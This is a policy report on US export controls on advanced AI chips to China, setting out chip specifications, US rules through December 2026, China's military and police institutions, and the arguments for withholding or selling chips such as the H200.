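# How US Chip Exports Could Spread Advanced AI Through China's Military and Security Services

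## Chips, export controls and China's security institutions

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. One official reason for the restrictions is the fear that the chips would strengthen China's armed forces, police and intelligence services. Since December 2025 the US government has nevertheless allowed some sales. Whether that was a mistake depends largely on how far and how fast access to advanced US chips would spread better AI to China's soldiers, police officers and intelligence analysts.

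Four links connect the sale of a chip to its use by any of them:

1. Chips to computing power. Chinese firms have to receive the chips, house them in data centres with enough electricity and cooling, and wire them together. The product is compute, or computing power: the number of operations a set of chips can do, or has done, for an AI model.
2. Computing power to better models. Developers spend compute on building models and on running them. The result also depends on data, on engineering skill and on what developers can copy from rivals, for instance by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.
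3. Models to security institutions. A military unit or police bureau has to obtain the model. It can sign a contract with the developer, go through a state-owned supplier, or download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines.
4. Possession to working use. Staff have to connect the model to their own data, test it, learn when to trust it and change how they work.

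A gain at one link in the chain from chips to military or police use can shrink at the next. Doubling the compute does not make a model twice as good, and a much better model changes little for a brigade that cannot supply it with sensor data. Delays also add up across links. Some routes skip links, as when a military laboratory obtains US chips and trains its own model without a civilian developer. A police bureau can also download a model trained entirely on Chinese chips, in which case US exports contributed nothing to the model.

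Most public evidence on Chinese military and police use of AI comes from procurement notices, in which a Chinese institution asks for bids or records an award. A request for eight Nvidia chips shows that an office wanted them, and an award shows that a supplier promised them, but neither proves that the chips arrived or were used.

### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Running the model mostly means multiplying those parameters by other numbers and adding up the results. An AI chip does many thousands of these calculations at once, far more than an ordinary processor does.

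Training builds a model by repeatedly feeding it data, measuring the error in its predictions and adjusting its parameters slightly to reduce that error. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, and inference takes about two per parameter for each token the model reads or writes.

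A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, is modest by current standards. Training it takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H200 chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, would need about 18 days. Ten thousand H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, would need about four months.

Fast arithmetic is not enough, because a chip has to fetch the parameters from memory before it can multiply them, and it has to fetch them again for each new token of an answer. Suppose the same model takes up 70 gigabytes. An H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second, so it can fetch the whole model at most 69 times a second, and a single user gets at most 69 tokens a second. The H20 manages 57. It has about a seventh of the H200's arithmetic speed and yet nearly keeps up at this step. (With many users at once the balance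 shifts back towards arithmetic, since one fetch then serves all of them.)

The speed of the links between chips matters most in training. A large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips, which must exchange results at every step. If the links are slow, the chips are idle much of the time.

The table gives manufacturers' specified peak figures for three Nvidia chips and the Ascend 910C, made by the Chinese company Huawei. The B200 represents Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the Hopper generation that includes the H20 and H200.

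| Chip | Trillion operations a second (16-bit) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Link speed (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 800 | 128 | 3.2 | 784 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 2,250 | about 180 | 8.0 | 1,800 |

Analysts often convert such chips into H200-equivalents, the number of H200s that would match their processing power. On the figures above, an H20 counts as 0.15, an Ascend 910C as about 0.8 and a B200 as about 2.3. The unit is useful for adding up stocks of different chips, but it leaves out memory, links and software, where Huawei's chips tend to fall behind. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, judge that the H200 keeps an advantage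 over the Ascend line in software maturity, large-cluster networking and performance per watt, though the gap narrows when engineers tune a system closely to the Chinese hardware. Huawei's September 2025 roadmap listed the next chip, the Ascend 950, at about half the H200's speed at 8-bit precision, but with faster links than the 910C.

### US policy from 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. In its announcement, BIS said China was using advanced computing to produce weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to improve the speed and accuracy of its military decisions, planning and logistics, and to improve autonomous military systems. BIS also said China was using it to commit human rights abuses, so the case for the controls concerned the police as well as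 the army from the start.

The 2022 rule covered chips with both a performance score of at least 4,800 and a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The score is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower links, which it could sell to China without a licence. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link threshold and added a test of performance per unit of chip area, which extended the controls to both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a score of about 2,400.

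US policy on exporting Nvidia's H20 chip to China reversed twice in 2025. The Trump administration halted exports in April. Three months later it assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from these sales, while Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. The Biden administration had issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 to set tiers of access to chips for the whole world. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

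On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25% of the revenue. BIS put this into a rule on 13 January 2026, replacing its presumption that it would refuse licences for such chips with a review of each application on its merits. The change applies to chips with a score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies with a score of about 15,800, but the B200 scores about 36,000 and does not. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* confirms that the January rule left Blackwell sales barred. Licences carry conditions, including a cap on volume and a ban on military end users. The government collects its 25% as an import tariff, so the chips, which are made in Taiwan, have to pass through a US testing laboratory on their way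 to China.

Tang and Tran find an old ambiguity in this decision. Officials have never decided whether the controls should cap China's capability, slow its growth or only influence the terms on which it grows, and each aim calls for different rules.

In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that H200 exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was restricting them with its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, had received their first deliveries by late August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive,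 told investors that the company was no longer shipping them and gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports the halt alongside Beijing's refusal to approve large-scale imports.

In early December 2026, US policy still permits H200 sales case by case, but Nvidia is making no licensed shipments. Blackwell sales remain barred. That leaves smuggling and renting as ways to get access to US chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smuggling occurs before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A Chinese company can also rent chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and use them over the internet.

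A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule in force since 19 November restricts the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide companies headquartered in China with computing power above a combined performance score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Data centres already above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips sent there will end up in China.

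The ban on selling Blackwell chips to China is based on licensing policy, which an administration can change without a vote. Congress is close to writing it into law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes three bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines in China. None of the three is law yet, but all were in the House text of the defence bill by 8 December, and Bloomberg, as relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security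 and Match Acts* (2026), reported that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

### Who does what in China's security institutions

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. It has four services: the Ground Force, the Navy, the Air Force and the Rocket Force, which operates most of China's land-based missiles. Five regional theatre commands direct joint operations.

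Much of the PLA's most data-heavy work happens outside the four services. In April 2024 Xi dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had combined space, cyber and electronic warfare, and divided its work among three arms that report to the Central Military Commission. The Cyberspace Force handles cyber operations, along with much of the PLA's electronic and psychological warfare. The Aerospace Force runs military satellites and space launches. The Information Support Force manages the networks and data systems that connect the rest of the PLA. A separate Joint Logistics Support Force manages supplies, transport and military hospitals. A language model that finds software flaws would be most obviously useful to the Cyberspace Force, while a model that sorts satellite pictures would suit the Aerospace Force. Both forces would depend on the Information Support Force to move the data.

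The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main civilian intelligence service. It spies abroad and hunts foreign spies at home, work that the United States divides between the CIA and the FBI. Its provincial departments run many operations themselves, and US prosecutors have charged private contractors with hacking on their behalf. Unlike army units and police bureaus, the ministry publishes very little about what it buys, so a lack of procurement notices is very weak evidence that it uses little AI.

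The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) heads the national police. Its work ranges from traffic and ordinary crime to political surveillance and online policing. The local public security bureaus it oversees buy a large share of the cameras, software and servers, so a purchase by one city's bureau is weak evidence about the police in general.

Two further groups supply these institutions. The first is the defence conglomerates, large state-owned companies that develop and build military equipment. AVIC makes aircraft, CASC and CASIC make rockets and missiles, NORINCO makes land weapons, CSSC builds warships, and CETC makes radars and other electronics. They also have large civilian businesses, and some sell to the police. CETC, for example, built the surveillance platform that police in Xinjiang have used to flag people for investigation.

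The military-linked universities do research and train engineers. The National University of Defense Technology belongs to the PLA and developed the Tianhe supercomputers. Seven civilian universities, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, have long-standing ties to the arms industry; Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology are the best known. The US government has put all eight on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign bodies that cannot be sent US goods without a licence. But the Seven Sons also teach ordinary students and publish ordinary research. A chip in a Beihang laboratory may be used for a missile project or a thesis on crop yields, and the procurement notice often does not show which.

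### Military-civil fusion and intelligentization

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military development. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015. It includes opening defence contracts to private companies, funding joint laboratories, setting common technical standards and sharing inventions between the civilian and military sectors. Chinese officials use the phrase less in public than they once did, but newer slogans express the same aim.

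The policy helps explain how models could reach security institutions, because it gives commercial developers a recognised way to become military suppliers, but it does not establish that every developer is one. A large internet company may sell the PLA nothing, ordinary cloud storage, or a model adapted for targeting, and determining which requires evidence about that company.

Intelligentization is the PLA's term for building AI into weapons, command, targeting and logistics. PLA theorists treat it as the third stage of modernisation, after mechanization (engines, armour, aircraft) and informatization (computers, sensors and networks). Official plans call for work on all three at once because much of the force has not finished the first two. The term covers jobs with very different computing needs. An officer who asks a system to draft and compare battle plans may want something close to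 a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the best performance achieved at the time. A drone that has to recognise a tank needs a small model that runs on a small onboard chip, and it can do this without a data centre full of H200s.

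## The case for withholding chips

Those who want to keep advanced US chips out of China argue that a sale to a Chinese internet company also helps China's armed forces, whatever the company intends. They include Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET); Gregory Allen, who worked on AI at the Pentagon; Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who handled technology policy in the Biden White House; and Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security risks of trade with China, takes a similar line. They stress different parts of the argument, but put together it runs as follows:

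1. Compute is the input that China's AI developers lack most.
2. More compute gives them better models and lets more people use those models.
3. China's best models come from civilian companies, and the PLA can adopt them.
4. An American seller cannot control what happens to the chips after delivery, or to the models that customers build with them.
5. A civilian sale is therefore partly a military one.

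Bresnick and Mast write about the PLA, but their reasoning would also cover a police bureau or the Ministry of State Security, since either can download the same models.

### Compute as the scarce input

Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, calls chip shortages the most significant threat to China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. China has plenty of good engineers, but its chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so they have to make AI chips on older tools in a process that wastes much of the output. In an April 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party traced how weak equipment leads to weaker chips, then to dependence on foreign data centres, and finally to models that lag behind.

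Estimates of the shortfall vary, but all are large. *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* (Smith and Burack, 2025), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites a Commerce Department official's figure of 200,000 advanced Huawei chips in 2025. It also cites other estimates near a million, compared with about 10 million chips from Nvidia. Bresnick puts Huawei's 2026 output of its newest chips at 750,000, equivalent to less than 1% of the computing capacity that its US competitors produce. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), read Huawei's published roadmap as a sign that the gap would widen. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told Congress in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

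Feith's ratio concerns chips that Washington does not license for China. The H200, which it does license, is much closer in speed to Huawei's chips. The case for withholding the H200 therefore depends more on how few chips Huawei can make than on how good each chip is.

USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), released on 18 November, reached a similar conclusion about the shortage. In a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI, from silicon to finished models, the commission wrote that chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, still lag behind those of Nvidia and its American rival AMD. It also found China behind in top-end chipmaking, memory, chipmaking tools and software, where developers everywhere rely on Nvidia's CUDA. It called the resulting gap in compute "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls on advanced chips" (quoted in Stan, 2026,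 *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*). On the military side, the commission wrote that China is trying to evade the controls "to gain the most advanced semiconductors that underpin its intelligentization drive". This finding does not establish how many chips the PLA has received.

Some of the best evidence of the shortage comes from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Smith and Burack report that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". According to industry reports cited in USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), the Chinese authorities then pushed DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and the attempt ran into trouble. Smith and Burack mention unstable chips, slow links between them and poor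 software. But the bulletin also cites claims that DeepSeek has since relied on Huawei and Cambricon hardware, and Bresnick concedes that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, has released a model trained on domestic chips. Chinese chips can therefore be used to train models, but there are too few of them and they are less convenient to use. US controls are not the only cause of the shortage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, testifying to the House Select Committee about Chinese labs in general, also blamed limited capital (Chan 2026).

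If compute is what China lacks most, it is hard to explain why Beijing has been holding up imports of the H200. Bresnick argues that Beijing is hedging. It tells data centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers, to build up a domestic industry, while companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba train their models on US chips in third countries. Smith and Burack make a related point about 2025, when Beijing told companies to stop buying the H20 but remained open to better chips that China could not copy. The hedging explanation is plausible, because companies would be unlikely to train abroad if they had enough chips at home. But it also weakens the case for withholding chips, because if Beijing puts self-sufficiency ahead of relieving the shortage, a US decision to sell will add less compute than the shortage alone would suggest.

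### From a civilian sale to a military benefit

Feith argues that scale matters more and more in frontier AI, because compute lets a developer train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. These uses compete for the same chips, so even a chip that is poor at training can help with it indirectly, by serving users and freeing other chips for research. Chinese officials appear to reason the same way. According to Bresnick, they have told AI companies to use Chinese chips for inference and are considering allowing H200s for advanced research and development.

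Advanced AI can spread from Chinese companies to the armed forces because commercial developers build the country's best models, and many release them with open weights. Bresnick points out that DeepSeek, which trained its models on US hardware, appears repeatedly in PLA procurement documents. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) devoted an annex of a November report on Chinese models to Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. Bresnick also suggests that the PLA may want general-purpose models in particular because Chinese strategists distrust their own chain of command, and systems that help officers decide might make up for a weak and inexperienced officer corps.

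Allen argued in *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies on the first chip controls, that under military-civil fusion the only dependable way to deny the chips to the PLA was to deny them to China as a whole. Earlier US rules had barred sales only to the Chinese military, which had got around them by buying through front companies.

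When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, Chairman Mast said that exporting advanced chips required confidence that they would not end up with the Chinese military. He pointed to repeated espionage, theft and diversion (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

The tracking or inventory checks that the act would require address only the first of two ways Bresnick says US chips can benefit the PLA. The PLA can acquire the chips itself, probably through third-party distributors, since Bresnick sees no indication that US companies supply it. It can also adopt a model that a Chinese company trained on US chips. In that case, the chips stay in the buyer's data centre, pass every inspection and comply with every licence condition, while the PLA downloads the model. Tracking devices cannot prevent this,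 so the second route is the stronger reason for refusing the sale altogether.

A civilian sale therefore brings some military benefit, though not necessarily a large one. Some supporters of withholding chips make claims that depend on a large benefit. In an interview that Martin and Al-Waheidi (2026) published as *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*, Allen warned that advanced American chips reaching China could threaten US military superiority. To support that warning, one has to show that the extra compute makes a big difference to the models and that the models make a big difference to the PLA.

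### How controls can leak and still work

Supporters of the controls say that smuggling is widespread and that the controls still hold China back. Both can be true, though critics sometimes treat them as contradictory. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Chinese company has $3 billion to spend and an H200 costs $30,000. If trade is free, it buys 100,000 chips. If sales are illegal, smugglers may charge $45,000 and find only 20,000 chips, so the company gets 80,000 fewer chips and pays 50% more for each. Smuggled chips also tend to come in small batches and without the manufacturer's support, which makes it harder to build them into one large training cluster.

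Smuggling is some evidence that compute is scarce in China, since few buyers would pay extra and risk losing their money for something they could easily get at home. Smith and Burack write that export controls were "never designed to be 100% effective indefinitely" but were meant to prolong a US lead during a critical period. Bresnick calls them a "delaying tactic" and wants the US military to use the extra time to protect its forces against AI-enabled surveillance and adopt AI faster.

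This argument assumes that smuggling brings China few chips compared with what legal trade would, and the evidence on that is unsettled. A Reuters review found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects that used restricted Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). At $30,000 a chip, each $3 billion would cover at most about 100,000 chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a much higher figure: restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that means 750,000 to a million chips. Reuters counted projects it could identify, while SemiAnalysis tried to estimate a total. If the higher figure is right, smuggling has brought in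 far more chips than licensed sales, which at $30,000 a chip came to some 80,000 in Nvidia's quarter to late October.

A leak of that size would mean that refusing licences achieves little without much stricter enforcement, which Bresnick also calls for. The controls could still be useful, because Chinese companies might have bought several million chips in an open market. It is uncertain whether Washington will tighten enforcement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December 2026, compares bargaining with Beijing to robust enforcement, and treats a middle path as more likely than either.

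### Every chip, or only large volumes

Chairman Mast applies the argument to sales of any size, saying it would be nonsensical to give China "any capability, inroad, or advantage" in AI. The reasoning about leaks supports a narrower conclusion. A military laboratory that wants eight or eighty chips can pay almost any price, and the chips would fit in a few suitcases. Controls can make such purchases slower and riskier but are unlikely to stop them. A company training a frontier model needs tens of thousands of chips in one place for months, so a limit on quantity constrains it. The argument is therefore strongest against large sales to civilian developers, even though the PLA's own chip purchases get most of the headlines.

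On this reading, a licensed quota would do little harm if it stayed small relative to China's own production. The argument also applies to weaker chips, since enough H20s can replace a smaller number of H200s. Smith and Burack objected to the H20 on these grounds, and more strongly to the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia was developing for China. They add that Nvidia cannot meet demand, so making chips for China leaves fewer for American buyers. That objection holds only while the shortage lasts and matters only for large orders.

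The same argument applies to rented chips, because a model trained in Malaysia is as useful to the PLA as one trained in Beijing. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar, the committee's chair, welcomed the November rule on remote access for closing a loophole that he said China had exploited for years.

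Bresnick accepts that several military applications, especially in computer vision, do not necessarily require advanced chips, and that stricter controls would not endanger all of China's military AI ambitions.

### What would weaken the case

If Chinese companies stopped renting computing power abroad and smugglers could no longer charge extra for chips, compute would probably no longer be the scarcest input. Rising chip output at Huawei would be another sign, but only if developers could train leading models on its chips without long delays.

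The gap between Chinese and American models is another test of the case for withholding chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could slip as much as nine months behind, and lists export controls among the causes. If compute is decisive, the gap should grow as American companies build more data centres. The case is much weaker if Chinese developers keep pace with a small fraction of the compute. Distillation makes the gap harder to interpret, since the House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A steady gap might show only that copying works, so the gap will be more informative if American companies stop the copying.

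The case for withholding chips would also be weaker if the PLA relied mostly on small models, or on open-weight models it already has. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so withholding chips now affects only later ones. *Two Loops*, a USCC staff paper (Luong, 2026), raises a related difficulty. It describes how Chinese developers attract users by giving models away or charging little for them, and how those users' work improves the models and attracts more users. By March 2026 developers had built over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. An advantage gained through wide use depends less on having the largest training cluster.

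Lastly, the controls might help the institutions they are meant to hold back. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, reports on research that found Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions. Bresnick, however, thinks strict controls would now add little to China's drive for self-sufficiency, because Beijing already expects Washington to cut it off. A shortage of chips may also push Chinese developers towards state-backed investors. DeepSeek at first avoided all outside capital, but in 2026 it entered talks to raise $7.35 billion in a round led by a state-backed fund. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy publication, attributes DeepSeek's preference for such investors mainly to the compute they can provide. If other developers follow, withholding chips could bring them closer to the state while slowing their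 models.

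## The case for selling chips

Supporters of licensed sales agree with supporters of a ban that China should not have America's best AI chips. But they would sell China chips a generation or two old under license, arguing that refusing to do so helps Huawei more than it hurts the PLA. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has made this case most often. David Sacks made it as President Trump's AI adviser when the administration reopened sales of the H20 in July 2025 and approved the H200 that December.

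In a December 2025 talk, reproduced in CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), Huang ranked three aims for the United States. It should first keep sensitive technology from its adversaries, then make sure American companies get the best chips before anyone else, and then compete everywhere, because foreign sales pay for research. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, he again put America first in line for chips and added that the country does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

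Supporters of chip sales argue that they would do little harm because the PLA will not rely on a rival's hardware, China already has enough chips for military needs, selling older chips leaves the US lead intact, and licences can keep military buyers out. They also argue that a ban would give Huawei a protected market and give up Chinese developers' reliance on American software.

### How much harm a sale does

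On CNN in July 2025, Huang said that China's military could not rely on American technology because Washington might cut it off at any time. This is plausible for weapons and command networks. A navy that ran its command system on imported chips could lose its supply during the crisis it built the system for, and it might also suspect that the chips allowed hidden access. A laboratory that trains an image-recognition model on Nvidia chips and then moves the finished model to Chinese ones takes much less risk, because if sales stop, it still has the model and its chips still work.

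Huang has become less sure of this premise, or at least less willing to defend it. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reports that he was once certain China was not using American chips to train its weapons. He offered no such assurance when House lawmakers questioned him for nearly 12 hours on 1 December 2026. In any case, procurement records can help settle whether the PLA seeks US chips.

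Huang has also said that China has "all the chips they need", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. That seems unlikely for the whole country, since Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia, but it is much more plausible for the armed forces alone. Suppose the PLA took 1% of the 750,000 new chips that Bresnick expects Huawei to make in 2026, and that each had half the computing power of an H200. Those 7,500 chips could train the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier in about seven weeks, if Huawei's software kept them as busy as Nvidia's does. That many chips would be enough for many military jobs, but not for training a frontier model. If the PLA gets its frontier models from civilian companies, however, it depends on those companies' chips, and they do not have enough.

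The premise about older chips was stronger in July 2025 than it is now. At that time, Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said the United States should not sell China its best chips (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). By December the chip under discussion was the H200, which The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) describes as Nvidia's second most powerful. A B200 does the work of about 15 H20s but only 2.3 H200s, so a buyer needs far fewer H200s than H20s to match one.

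The administration has responded by limiting the quantity. Its January 2026 rule lets companies export no more than half as many chips as they sell at home, according to The Star. This keeps American purchases ahead, but a limit tied to American demand can still allow sales that are large compared with China's own production. Huang has ruled out selling Blackwell chips or their successor, Rubin, to China, according to Wccftech.

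The last of the four premises is that licences can exclude the military. Trump promised sales only to "approved customers", under conditions that protect national security, as MeriTalk reported. Sacks thought it easy to check where the chips were. *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled* (Alper, 2025) quotes him describing them as racks eight feet tall that weigh two tons and "don't walk out doors". That is true of the newest complete systems, but a server with eight H200s weighs about 130 kilograms. Huang made the same joke about two-ton chips in 2025, but in his 2026 testimony he wrote that he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Tracking chips also does not prevent the military from using downloaded models.

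In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, rejects the idea that chips are a military matter. He calls AI an information system with mostly civilian uses, and compares the controls to Washington's failed attempt in the 1990s to restrict exports of cryptography. The comparison works better for open-weight models than for chips, because anyone could copy encryption software for free, whereas very few factories can make an advanced AI chip.

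### What a ban does for Huawei

Huang's main example is 5G, the mobile network technology in which Huawei became a world leader. He says other countries' policies confined Huawei to China, where it had a billion phone users to itself. Huawei used that market to grow, he says, then exported its equipment along the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. He told House lawmakers in December 2026 that America could not repeat the mistake and "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China", according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

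A ban on AI chip sales would send Chinese buyers to Huawei. Their money would pay for better designs and more factories, and their engineers would find and fix the faults in Huawei's software. Huawei would then sell a cheaper and more mature product in the Gulf, Africa or Latin America. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, argued in September 2025 that American sales take revenue from Huawei and so slow its technical progress.

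Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) recommends selling China capable chips, though not the most capable, to weaken its incentive to build its own. It also argues that future AI services will divide their work between data centres and devices such as phones, laptops, cars and factory equipment, many of which Huawei already sells outside the United States. Foreign customers will buy American chips as long as they are clearly better, but if the gap narrows, a country that uses many Huawei devices will have good reason to choose Huawei data centres as well.

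This argument is the best part of the case because it does not depend on guesses about the PLA. But Huawei's supply is more constrained in AI chips than it was in 5G. Until Washington intervened in 2020, Huawei could have the chips for its network equipment made in Taiwan, so it could meet demand as it gained customers. Its AI chips have to come from Chinese factories, which cannot make enough of them. A protected market brings Huawei orders and money, but the money helps only as fast as it can be used to get new production lines working.

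Huang's growth figures also suggest that China would take longer to catch up than he implies. He said in 2025 that the Chinese chip industry was doubling every year while the industry elsewhere grew by 20–30%, and that at such rates it "doesn't take long to catch up". At those rates, a producer that starts at 1% of its rivals' output, slightly above Bresnick's estimate for Huawei, would need nine to eleven years to catch up, and longer if American output of AI chips grows faster than 30%.

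White House officials seem to have believed that Huawei was much closer to Nvidia. According to a press report that the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted in a letter to the commerce secretary, they approved H200 sales partly because they judged that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, and partly because they expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. The first judgment is reasonable on paper, but CloudMatrix uses 384 chips to match a system with 72 of Nvidia's, so Huawei has to make more than five times as many chips to supply the same computing power. The forecast of a few million chips also looks high compared with Bresnick's later estimate for Huawei's newest chips. Overestimating Huawei would have led officials to underestimate how much H200 sales would add to China's computing power.

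### What a seller gains from dependence

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

A Chinese internet company that trains its models on H200s, for example, writes its code for Nvidia's CUDA software and tunes it to the way Nvidia's chips store and exchange data. To switch to Huawei, its engineers would have to rewrite and debug the code and learn new tools, and the work grows with every project. The company therefore wants its next chips from Nvidia too, along with repairs and software updates. Each shipment needs a US licence, so Washington can threaten to stop shipments, and both the company and the Chinese government have a reason to avoid a cutoff.

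Washington could trade export licences for concessions in talks with Beijing, or save the threat of cutting off chip sales for a crisis over Taiwan. The sales could also benefit the United States without any threat, because Chinese engineers who work in CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, are not improving Huawei's software.

The threat to halt sales works slowly, however. Nvidia has rejected calls to build remote "kill switches" into its chips, according to FeedBagel's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declines Senate testimony request from Sen. Warren*, so nobody can turn off a chip after delivery. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H200s and plans to add 50,000 a year. If Washington halts sales, the company keeps the chips it has. A year later it has a third fewer than it planned, though the shortfall is smaller if Huawei fills part of the gap. That may matter in a long negotiation but would have very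 little effect in a short war.

A seller might gain leverage over buyers more quickly through maintenance. Huang told shareholders in June 2026 that data centres built on smuggled chips were unworkable (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*). If that is right, chips without Nvidia's support soon lose much of their value. Yet buyers have kept acquiring smuggled chips, in very large numbers if Nanos and colleagues are right.

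Washington's reversals over the H20 in 2025 taught Chinese companies that the supply of American chips was unreliable. It makes sense for them to buy Nvidia chips while they can, while also paying engineers to prepare to switch to Huawei's. Sales would then add to China's compute without making it much more dependent on American chips.

Supporters of chip sales cannot claim both that China has all the chips it needs and that it would suffer badly without American ones, unless they mean different buyers. If Huawei's chips are nearly as good and plentiful as Nvidia's, selling Nvidia's does little harm, but Chinese buyers have no reason to fear losing access to them. If Huawei's chips are far behind, a threat to stop sales is serious, but each sale also gives China substantial help.

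### If the PLA refuses American chips

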